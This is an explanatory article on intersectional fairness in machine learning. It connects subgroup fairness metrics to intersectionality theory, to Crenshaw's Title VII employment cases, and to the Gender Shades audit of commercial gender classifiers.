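# Multi-attribute fairness and intersectionality in machine learning

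## How fairness research and intersectionality each think about groups

Fairness research in machine learning studies whether models treat some groups of people worse than others. A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions, such as which applicants will repay a loan or do well in a job. Lenders, employers and courts use such predictions, and a model trained on records of unequal treatment can repeat it. Researchers usually check for this by sorting people into groups and comparing the model's results across them.

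Intersectionality is a tradition of inquiry and political practice that studies how systems such as racism and sexism jointly produce inequality. It grew out of Black feminist activism in the United States, and legal scholars and sociologists have developed it since the late 1980s. Computer scientists later adopted the word for tests that cover groups such as Black women as well as women and Black people in general. The two fields share many examples but define groups differently. In fairness research, a group is a set of people for whom one can calculate a rate, whereas in intersectionality it is a position within relations of power that have a history.

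### Measuring fairness on one attribute

Fairness tests start from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability that is legally or morally suspect as a basis for unequal treatment. A group defined by a single attribute, such as all women, is called a marginal group. (The term comes from the totals in the margins of a statistical table, not from marginalisation.) According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023), most early research took a single-axis approach, examining one protected attribute at a time.

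The simplest measure is statistical parity, which requires equal rates of a favourable decision across groups. A lender that approves 40% of men satisfies it by approving 40% of women. The measure does not depend on who would have repaid.

The equal error rates criterion compares how often a model makes mistakes for each group. A lending model can refuse someone who would have repaid (a false negative) or approve someone who then defaults (a false positive). If it refuses 10% of the men who would have repaid and 30% of the women who would have, its false negative rates are unequal, even if it approves men and women at the same overall rate. Which error matters more depends on the use. In fraud detection, a positive means accusing someone of fraud, so false positives are the more harmful error.

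Calibration applies to models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Gohar and Cheng explain that when six in ten people in a set turn out positive, the predicted probability should be 0.6. Calibration across groups requires that, among people with a score of 0.6, six in ten women and six in ten men turn out positive.

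These measures can conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. A model that made no errors would approve exactly those people, but it would fail statistical parity because the groups' approval rates would differ. To pass, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what the lender owes each group and how far to trust the data behind the repayment rates.

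Another measure, the impact ratio, comes from US employment practice. It is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer who falls below it can still show that the selection procedure is job-related and necessary to the business. Gohar and Cheng therefore overstate the rule when they write that US law declares an outcome biased below 0.8.

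The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute against job discrimination. In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, an agenda projected final action in November 2026, but the commission had not yet issued a final rule. Even without the guidelines, employers could still be liable for neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, as Daily Report's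 *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out. Separately, computer science researchers have built fairness measures on the same ratio.

### Two attributes at once

All of these measures can miss a disparity that appears only when two attributes combine. For example, a model might choose from 400 applicants, 100 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and select only the Black men and the white women.

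| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

An auditor finds that a model accepts 50% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, and the same share of men and women. Both impact ratios are 1.0, a perfect score. Yet the model has rejected every Black woman and every white man, and their impact ratio is zero. When a model looks fair on each attribute alone but is unfair to people with some combination of them, researchers call it fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a wanted result.

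Marginal rates hide the disparity because each is an average of two subgroup rates, and 100% and 0% average to 50% whether the applicants are grouped by race or by gender. Error rates can hide it in the same way. If half of each subgroup is qualified, the model rejects half of the qualified applicants in every marginal group, but none of the qualified Black men and all of the qualified Black women. Checking calibration only on marginal groups can also miss subgroup differences. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5, when the true success rate is 80% for Black men and white women and 20% for Black women and white men. The score is exactly right for Black people, white people, men and women, but wrong by 30 percentage points for every subgroup.

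Real models are unlikely to be this lopsided, but milder disparities can also go undetected. Suppose a model selects 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women, again from equal numbers of applicants. The selection rate is then 55% for men and 45% for women, an impact ratio of 0.82. The ratio for Black against white applicants is also 0.82. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold, even though Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white men, which is below it.

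An intersectional subgroup, such as Black women, is defined by a combination of attributes. Subgroup fairness requires a chosen statistic to be roughly equal across these subgroups. For selection rates, this is stricter than requiring equality across marginal groups, which are defined by a single attribute. If all four subgroups have the same selection rate, the marginal groups must have that rate too, because each marginal group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. But as the table shows, subgroup rates can differ even when the marginal rates match.

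Combining attributes quickly multiplies the number of groups. With *n* attributes of two values each, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, which means four for two attributes, eight for three, and 1,024 for ten. Testing the same ten attributes one at a time involves only 20 groups. An auditor who also wants the groups in between, such as Black women of any age, has three options for each attribute (one value, the other, or either). This makes 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 groups, excluding the group that contains everybody, or 59,048 for ten attributes. Ten thousand applicants spread evenly over 1,024 combinations would leave an average of fewer than ten people in each, too few for a reliable rate. Gohar and Cheng count this sparsity among the distinctive problems of the field, along with deciding how finely to divide people.

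### From the Combahee River Collective to Crenshaw

The writers who founded intersectionality had political aims and were not trying to fill in a table of groups. One early text is *A Black Feminist Statement* (1977), written by Barbara Smith, Beverly Smith and Demita Frazier of the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in Boston in 1974. Many in the group had been active in the civil rights, Black nationalist or women's movements. They had come to want a politics that opposed racism, unlike that of white women, and opposed sexism, unlike that of Black and white men.

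The statement holds that "the major systems of oppression are interlocking", and names racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression. The members found it hard to separate these because they usually experienced them at the same time. They wrote that some oppression is "neither solely racial nor solely sexual", such as the history of white men raping Black women as a weapon of political repression. Separate counts of racist and sexist acts could each include such a crime without explaining it.

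The collective combined analysis with action. Members worked on abortion rights and against sterilisation abuse, and they discussed opening a refuge for battered women in a Black community. They also concluded that if Black women were free, everyone else would have to be free too, since Black women's freedom would require destroying every system of oppression.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined "intersectionality" in her 1989 article *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Smith, 2013, *Black Feminism and Intersectionality*). She used employment suits by Black women to criticise what she called the single-axis framework of discrimination law. She argued that this framework looks at the members of each group who are privileged in other respects, so race discrimination comes to mean what happens to Black people with sex or class privilege, and sex discrimination what happens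 to white women with class privilege. Crenshaw described the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She added that just including Black women in an existing analytical structure would not solve the problem, because the structure itself needed rethinking.

### Collins's matrix of domination

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins (1990) developed a fuller theory of interlocking systems in *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*. She rejected what she called additive approaches, which start with gender and then add variables such as race, class and age. She instead treated these as parts of one overarching structure, assuming that each system needs the others to function. For example, the ideal of a family with a wife at home and a husband earning a "family wage" looks like a norm about gender, but Collins argued that it is embedded in specific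 race and class formations and is far from universal.

Collins calls the whole structure the matrix of domination. Race, class and gender are axes within it, and sexuality, religion and age may be others. People experience and resist domination at three levels: in their personal lives, in the culture of their communities, and in institutions such as schools and the media. Almost everybody holds a mixed position. White women, for example, are penalized for their gender and privileged by their race, and Collins wrote that the matrix contains few pure victims or oppressors. She also didn't think the axes were interchangeable. She suggested that racial oppression had helped to create Black communities with their own institutions and cultures of resistance, while gender cuts across those communities and resistance to gender oppression has fewer such bases.

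In a later article, *The Difference That Power Makes*, Collins (2017) drew on dictionary senses of "matrix": a mould in which something takes shape, or an environment in which something develops. This is different from the grid of numbers that a reader who comes from statistics may picture. The matrix also differs from place to place. Slavery and colonial rule marked both the United States and Brazil, but racism, capitalism and sexism combined differently in each. Collins held that neither pattern can be reduced to the other, or to general principles without the history. A racial category moved from one country's data to the other's would lose much of its meaning, even with the same label.

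### The six themes

Collins also wrote that intersectionality has no standard definition. She and the sociologist Sirma Bilge have offered a working definition and six themes that recur across the tradition. Collins and Bilge (2020), in *Intersectionality Revisited*, present the themes as guideposts rather than requirements. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, later turned them into questions for papers on AI fairness, which makes it easier to see how each theme applies to auditing a model.

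Intersectionality primarily studies social inequality. Collins and Bilge refuse to treat inequality as natural or inevitable, so they always look for what caused a gap between groups. Fairness metrics measure these gaps. Ovalle and colleagues accept that such metrics help reduce harm, but they want researchers to examine the social and historical setting as well.

Intersectionality explains groups largely in terms of power. Collins and Bilge understand power as a relationship that creates the categories of winner and loser. They trace it through four domains: structural (organisations and governments), cultural (ideas and media), disciplinary (the rewards and punishments of everyday life) and interpersonal (the effects on individual identities). This is why they object to writing "race" when one means racism. The "-ism" marks an unjust system, and that meaning is lost when race, class and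 gender are listed as types of identity. For an AI system, Ovalle and colleagues locate power in human choices about what to build, what data to collect, where to deploy the product and how to define fairness.

Relationality means looking for connections between things that people usually treat as separate or opposed, including theory and activism. Collins and Bilge call this "both/and" rather than "either/or" thinking. Attending to social context means specifying where and when an analysis applies, because intersectionality works differently in South Africa, India and Canada. Ovalle and colleagues warn against optimising a model for "Indigenous people" in general, since the label lumps together peoples who live in very different circumstances.

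Ovalle and colleagues observe that in AI fairness, "complexity" often means reducing unfairness across a large number of groups. Collins and Bilge instead use the word for the difficulty of addressing all their other themes at once in a specific setting. They reject trying to repair an exclusion by adding the missing people to a framework that others have already set. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that complexity in the design of an AI system could involve working with the people whom earlier systems harmed.

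The purpose of intersectionality is social justice. Collins and Bilge note that people have long used better explanations of inequality to defend that inequality, so they do not consider explanation enough. They also caution that a study in their own field does not advance justice merely because it examines inequality.

### Three claims and what a table can reach

This body of thought contains at least three separate claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

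One claim of intersectionality is that combined disadvantage can differ from the sum of its parts. A subgroup table can in principle test this claim if the outcome is countable and the groups are large enough. For example, a model might select 60% of white men, 50% of white women and 50% of Black men. The rates for white women and Black men are each ten percentage points below the rate for white men. Adding the two gaps predicts a rate of 40% for Black women. If their actual rate is 40%, the disadvantages have simply added up. If it is 20%, there is a further shortfall of 20 points that neither attribute alone predicts. Statisticians call this departure from the sum an interaction.

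Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Adding the differences predicts a selection rate of 40% for Black women, while multiplying the ratios predicts 41.7%, so an observed rate of 40% matches the first prediction and is slightly below the second. A result can also be unfair without an interaction. At 40%, Black women fall below the four-fifths threshold even though adding the differences fully predicts their rate. Crenshaw was writing about experience and its treatment in law, and a selection rate records little of either.

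Mutual constitution is the claim that social categories, or the systems behind them, partly make one another what they are. Collins and Bilge write that no "pure" racism exists, because racism and heterosexism gain meaning in relation to each other. A subgroup table, whose categories must be defined before anyone can fill it in, can show that outcomes differ between Black women and white women. But the same numbers could appear whether or not race has helped to make womanhood mean something different for each group. Determining whether it has requires history, theory and other kinds of evidence.

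The remaining claim is that research should study power, meaning the institutions and practices that sort people into groups and give some groups advantages over others, in order to change it. A table can give an employer, a court or a campaign evidence of where outcomes diverge. But it cannot identify who created these institutions and practices or who benefits from them, and a model can reach equal rates in every cell while they remain unchanged.

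## The employment cases behind Crenshaw's argument

Crenshaw based her 1989 argument on three lawsuits that Black women brought under Title VII. In each case the plaintiffs sued on behalf of a wider group, and much of the outcome depended on which group the judges would let them represent.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

General Motors hired no Black women before Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. By 1970 its St. Louis assembly plant had employed only one, a janitor. White women worked there in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off workers under a "last hired, first fired" rule in its union agreement, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued. As Judge Bright summarised their case on appeal, they argued that the seniority system perpetuated the effect of past discrimination.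 A Black woman the company would not have hired in 1963 could not have built up seniority since then.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (Wangelin, 1976), the trial judge ruled for the company without a full trial. He held that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He saw no sex discrimination for the seniority system to carry forward because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. He dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against the company. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was not purely about race. Crenshaw notes that the other suit, which partly succeeded, never dealt with the seniority system.

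Wangelin feared that a combined claim would create a "super-remedy" and give Black women greater standing than Black men. He also foresaw new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Title VII lists five characteristics (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin), which can be combined in 26 ways, even without counting different races or religions separately. This is difficult for an auditor who wants to test every combination, but less so for a court, which hears about one combination at a time from a plaintiff who has to prove her case. The worry about greater standing is also weak, since the same rule would let a Black man sue over treatment aimed at Black men.

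Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's "reverse discrimination" claim on Wangelin's grounds, even though such a claim usually combines race and sex too. If he had to argue race alone, the employer could point to its treatment of white women, and if he had to argue sex alone, it could point to its treatment of Black men. She concluded that courts saw Black women as a compound class because they measured everyone against white men without noticing that white men also have a race and a sex.

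In 1977 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the layoff claim for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just ruled that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems even when they carry forward discrimination from before the Act. Recognising Black women as a class would therefore probably not have saved this claim.

### Moore v. Hughes Helicopters

Tommie Moore, a Black woman, worked for a helicopter manufacturer in Culver City, California. She claimed that it discriminated in choosing supervisors and in filling the top six of its 20 labour grades, which included highly skilled craft jobs. Judge Choy (1983), in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc*, set out the company's figures by race and sex:

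| Group | Supervisors, January 1976 | Supervisors, June 1979 | Top labour grades, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43 (77%) | 64 (70%) | 339 (78%) |
| White women | 1 (2%) | 3 (3%) | 6 (1%) |
| Black men | 5 (9%) | 10 (11%) | 35 (8%) |
| Black women | 0 (0%) | 2 (2%) | 0 (0%) |
| Everyone, including other groups | 56 | 91 | 435 |

Moore wanted to represent all the women and all the Black employees in her bargaining unit, the workers her union covered, but the courts let her represent only Black women. The trial court had serious doubts about whether she could represent white women, because she had complained to the EEOC of discrimination against her as a Black woman and never simply as a woman. It excluded Black men partly because it concluded from her testimony that she did not believe the company discriminated against them in choosing supervisors.

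Crenshaw objects that a white woman who alleges discrimination "against females" may be no better able to represent all women than a Black woman is. The white woman's claim sounds more general only because she doesn't need to mention her race.

The restriction also limited the evidence Moore could use. She was suing over the disproportionate effect of the company's practices, known in law as disparate impact, and such a case depends on statistics. She could no longer rely on the figures for women as a whole, who held only six of the 91 supervisory posts in June 1979.

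Black women made up 4.9% of the bargaining unit on average, so one would expect four or five among 91 supervisors, but there were two. Two more promotions would have met the expected share, so the court would not accept the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Probability supports the court's caution on this narrow point. If each post had independently had a 4.9% chance of going to a Black woman, there would have been two or fewer Black women supervisors about 17% of the time.

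At the same 4.9%, one would expect about 21 Black women among the 435 employees in the top labour grades. There were none, which is almost impossible by chance. But the court counted only qualified candidates, and held that Moore had not shown that any Black women were qualified. It also cited figures showing that Black women held 0.2% of comparable jobs in Los Angeles. At that rate, one would expect about one Black woman among 435 employees, and finding none is unremarkable. The choice of comparison pool therefore mattered more than the sample size, but it was open to challenge because the low Los Angeles figure could reflect discrimination by other employers.

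### Payne v. Travenol

The third suit began in 1972 and concerned a pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi. Two Black women and a Black man sued over race discrimination on behalf of all Black employees and job applicants. The following year one of the women, Willie Mae Payne, added a claim of sex discrimination, and the man withdrew, citing his religious views. The company then asked the trial court to narrow the class to Black women, and the court agreed. It reasoned that the women would try to prove that the company kept them out of better-paid jobs as material handlers, so they could not represent Black men who wanted to keep those jobs. The court did not notify the men that they were no longer part of the case.

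Unlike Moore, the women could still use statistics on race as a whole, and they proved discrimination against Black workers of both sexes. For example, the company required a twelfth-grade education for office jobs, which ruled out 82% of Black men over 25 and 89% of Black women. Yet the court gave back pay and seniority only to the women, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion of Black men in 1982.

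Judge Goldberg dissented on this point in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.* He argued that the conflict was largely illusory, because a court order could affect only future vacancies and would not remove any man from his job. Members of every such class compete for a limited number of jobs, so by the majority's reasoning, he added, Payne could not have represented other Black women either. He also wrote that women who suffered both kinds of discrimination would not be entitled to "double relief", since back pay only makes up for what a worker lost, and this answers Wangelin's fear of a super-remedy.

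In Crenshaw's view, the ruling forced Black women to either keep quiet about the sexism they faced or risk losing the right to represent Black men. She thought this dilemma helped explain why many Black people regarded talk of Black women's particular interests as divisive.

### What Crenshaw drew from the cases

Crenshaw expected readers to find her criticisms inconsistent. She objected that the judge in DeGraffenreid had treated Black women as the same as white women, but that judges in the other two cases had treated them as too different to represent anyone else. She replied with an analogy to a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several cars from different directions, can cause an accident. A Black woman can likewise be harmed in more than one way. Sometimes she suffers much the same discrimination as white women, and sometimes much the same as Black men. Often she suffers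 the combined effects of racist and sexist practices, and sometimes she is discriminated against specifically as a Black woman, in a way that is not the sum of the two.

Crenshaw also applied the analogy to legal remedies. Skid marks do not always show which driver caused a crash, and she compared the courts to people who will not call an ambulance until they know who was responsible.

Crenshaw attributed the pattern to the question courts usually asked, which was whether the plaintiff would have been treated fairly but for her race, or but for her sex. White women and better-off Black men can answer it most easily because they have only one disadvantage, and their experience becomes the standard for everyone in their group. She pictured a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch for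 anyone who can say that only the ceiling keeps them out, so those at the top of the pile can climb through while most of the others stay below.

### What a subgroup test would catch

A subgroup test would avoid the error in DeGraffenreid, because an auditor who calculated a hiring rate for Black women could not mistake the hiring of white women for evidence that Black women had a fair chance. The test would also detect all four kinds of harm that Crenshaw described, if they affected selection rates. In the invented figures below, an employer has equal numbers of applicants from each subgroup and always selects 30% of Black women.

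| Black women are harmed | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Impact ratio by sex | Impact ratio by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As women | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| As Black people | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| By both at once | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Specifically as Black women | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Black women's impact ratio is 0.60 in every row, so a subgroup test flags every row. Single-axis tests flag the first three rows but miss the last, where both ratios just meet the four-fifths threshold. However, the rates don't identify the cause of a disparity. The third row could have resulted from two separate practices or from a single manager's prejudices, and the table cannot distinguish between them.

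Moore's case shows the risk of testing subgroups alone. Black women are also women and Black people, and only those larger groups may provide enough data to reveal a disparity that affects them. An auditor can avoid the choice the courts forced on Moore by reporting results for both marginal groups and subgroups. Statistical methods can help with small samples, but they cannot determine which people belong in the comparison.

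Crenshaw's complaint about privileged members is harder to address. A table broken down by race and sex gives Black women their own row, so white women's results no longer stand in for theirs. But Crenshaw was also writing about class, and the table would still average well-off Black women with poor ones. Adding class would make the groups smaller, and the same problem would recur within them.

Crenshaw concluded that inclusion is not enough, and passing a subgroup fairness test would not resolve that objection. She argued that discrimination law tries only to stop race and sex from interfering with decisions it otherwise assumes are fair. Subgroup fairness has a similar limit, since Hughes could have promoted all four groups at equal rates and kept the same 20 grades, with the same distance between the bottom and the top. Crenshaw wanted politics and law to begin with the needs of the most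 disadvantaged, and thought workers might gain more by challenging such a hierarchy together than by guarding their own places in it. Moore's suit might have been a step in that direction if the courts had let her represent everyone she wanted to.

### Combined claims since 1980

Before Crenshaw wrote, one appeals court had already rejected the reasoning in DeGraffenreid. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, worked for a non-profit agency in Texas that had promoted a Black man instead of her. The trial court found no race discrimination, since the man was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts. It made no finding on whether the agency had discriminated against her as a Black woman.

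Judge Randall's 1980 opinion in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* held that if an employer discriminates against Black women, its fair treatment of Black men and white women is "irrelevant". The court relied on the word "or" in Title VII's list of characteristics, and on Congress's refusal to limit the ban to discrimination based "solely" on sex. It also drew on "sex-plus" cases, in which employers had mistreated only some women, such as those with young children. The court thought it would be illogical to protect mothers as a subgroup but not Black women. Jefferies did not win outright, because the court sent her combined claim back for new findings.

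Randall disagreed with her two colleagues on this and explained why in a note to the opinion. The sex-plus cases paired sex with a neutral factor such as having children, so they did not settle how to prove a claim based on two protected characteristics. She wanted the trial court to examine that question first. Her concern had some merit, because recognising a subgroup does not determine whom its members may represent or which statistics they may use. The same appeals court decided Payne only two years after Jefferies.

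At least three federal appeals courts later "hesitantly embraced" such claims by Black women, according to the law article *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*. In 2020 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, went further by allowing a "sex-plus-age" claim from casino workers who said they had lost their jobs because they were older women, even though Title VII does not list age. The court also acknowledged that the statute covers combinations of the characteristics it does list, such as sex and race, as Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Says Title VII Allows “Sex-Plus-Age” Claims* reported.

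The Tenth Circuit relied on Bostock v. Clayton County, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous month. JD Supra recounts an example from that decision in which an employer that fires every Yankees fan does not discriminate by sex, but one that fires only the female fans does. Bloomberg Law's *Older Working Women Protected Against Intersectional Job Bias* (2020) explained that a worker need not show bias against her whole subgroup, because Title VII protects individuals. A Black woman who can show that her employer treated her worse because of her race and sex may therefore not need statistics on her subgroup. But if she challenges a neutral-looking practice for its disparate impact, she still has to compare groups, and may face Moore's problem of small numbers.

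## Gender Shades: an audit of face analysis by skin type and gender

In Moore's case, the employer's records determined how many Black women the statistics could cover. A software auditor can instead choose the test cases and make every subgroup large enough to measure. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It was the first study to report the accuracy of such programs by gender and skin type together, and it received more than 3,400 citations in five years.

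The 2018 audit tested gender classifiers, which label a face "female" or "male" and so leave out anyone who is neither. It did not test face recognition, although people often cite the results as if it had. Face recognition systems compare faces to work out who someone is, and police forces use them to look for suspects.

### Building the face set

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing sets of test photographs. One was IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures that was designed to be geographically diverse. Nearly 80% of the people in it had lighter skin, and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. A classifier could get all of those women wrong and still score above 95%. In the other set, Adience, 86% of the people had lighter skin.

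Gender Shades therefore introduced its own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, made from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites publish their photographs under permissive licences. The members came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The dataset contained about 270 darker-skinned women, 320 darker-skinned men, 300 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

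Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race, partly because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones. Testing a program on lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how well it works on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. And skin tone has a plausible physical link to the task, because manufacturers often calibrate default camera settings for lighter skin, which can leave darker faces badly exposed.

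Gender Shades used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin into six types. Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled the photographs, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, because using two broad groups reduces the effect of labels that are off by one type. The scale is skewed towards lighter skin, as three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance.

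### Error rates for the four subgroups

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where the systems were developed. None of the companies published its classifier's accuracy on standard tests or described its training data.

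| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

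The paper calls these rates "1 − PPV", which normally means the share of a classifier's "female" labels that are wrong. The paper's figures are consistent with each other only if the rates are the share of each group's faces that the classifier got wrong, so IBM's classifier labelled about a third of the darker-skinned women as men.

A single-axis test would already have shown that every classifier did worse on women and on darker skin, so this isn't fairness gerrymandering in the strict sense. The subgroup rates show that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the set but between 61% and 72% of each classifier's errors. Face++'s error rate of 16.5% for darker skin is an average of 34.5% for women and 0.7% for men. An engineer who saw only the average might have looked for a fault that affected all darker faces.

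Skin type in this set is closely tied to country. Only 3% of the European parliamentarians had darker skin, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, so differences in image quality could have caused the gap in error rates. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of consistent quality and whose skin types varied most. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The other two programs also did far worse on darker-skinned women than on any other subgroup. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the South African set had fewer than 30 lighter-skinned women.

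### Whether the whole is greater than the sum

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, applied Crenshaw's phrase "greater than the sum" to these results. Whether the phrase fits the numbers depends on how one calculates the sum. Kong also describes the darker-skinned women as Black women and says every program failed on about three in ten of them, although Microsoft's failed on about two in ten.

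IBM's classifier misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Its error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. If the two gaps added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would be 0.3 + 6.8 + 11.7 = 18.8%. The observed rate was 34.7%, almost 16 points more, so there is a large interaction on the additive scale.

The rates can also be compared as ratios. Lighter-skinned women had about 24 times the error rate of lighter-skinned men, and darker-skinned men had 40 times. If these ratios multiplied, darker-skinned women would have about 950 times the rate of lighter-skinned men, or 284%. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so analysts often use odds instead, the number of wrong labels for every right one. Multiplying the odds ratios gives an expected error rate of 78% for darker-skinned women. The observed rate was less than half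 that, so by this measure the combination raised errors less than the separate effects would predict.

The same sums for all three companies give these predictions for darker-skinned women:

| Method | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the differences | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |
| Multiplying the ratios of error rates | undefined | 5.3% | 284% |
| Multiplying the odds ratios | undefined | 5.3% | 78% |
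| Multiplying the ratios of accuracy rates | 7.6% | 5.9% | 18.0% |
| Observed error rate | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

The last method multiplies ratios of accuracy, the share of faces each program got right. For IBM, its result agrees with simple addition and contradicts the other two multiplicative methods. Error ratios cannot be calculated for Microsoft because its program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, which would mean dividing by zero. Face++ is the only program whose combined effect is greater than the separate effects of skin type and gender predict under every method, because darker skin made almost no difference to its error rate for men and a very large difference for women.

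The odds scale is reasonable to try because classifiers usually compute a score for each face and apply a cutoff, labelling faces on one side "female" and those on the other "male". Suppose that being a woman and having darker skin each shift the score a fixed distance towards the wrong side. When nearly every face in a group is far from the cutoff, one shift moves few of them across it, but a second shift of the same size can move many more. The error rate for darker-skinned women would then exceed the additive prediction even though neither attribute changed the other's effect on the score.

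IBM's ratios also depend on very few faces. The 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men represents one error among about 385 men. If the program had misclassified eight of them, the odds prediction would have dropped from 78% to 33%, just below the rate the audit found, while the additive prediction would have changed by less than two percentage points. Among the South Africans, IBM's program misclassified no lighter-skinned women. Multiplying either the error ratios or the odds ratios therefore gives a predicted error rate of zero for darker-skinned women, but the observed rate was 33.1%.

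An advantage of the additive scale for judging harm is that it counts people. Out of every 100 darker-skinned women, IBM's classifier mislabelled about 16 more than expected from the two separate gaps. No scale explains the cause of this excess. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data. The companies had also set cutoffs that customers could not adjust, and a different cutoff would have divided the errors differently. Separating these causes would require an experiment that changed one of them at a time. Whether race and gender constitute each other is a separate question.

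### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the findings became public. All three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two more companies.

The gap in error rates between the best and worst subgroups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Darker-skinned women gained most. Error rates across the whole set also fell, so no company had to make its product worse for other people. The newly audited programs, from Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos, performed much like the original three had in 2017. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while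 neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

The contrast suggests that public naming worked, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we cannot tell how fast they were improving without it. The companies did not have the photographs, but the paper described the set well enough for them to reconstruct it and tune their products to it. IBM ran its own version of the test and announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the labels its program gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every label.

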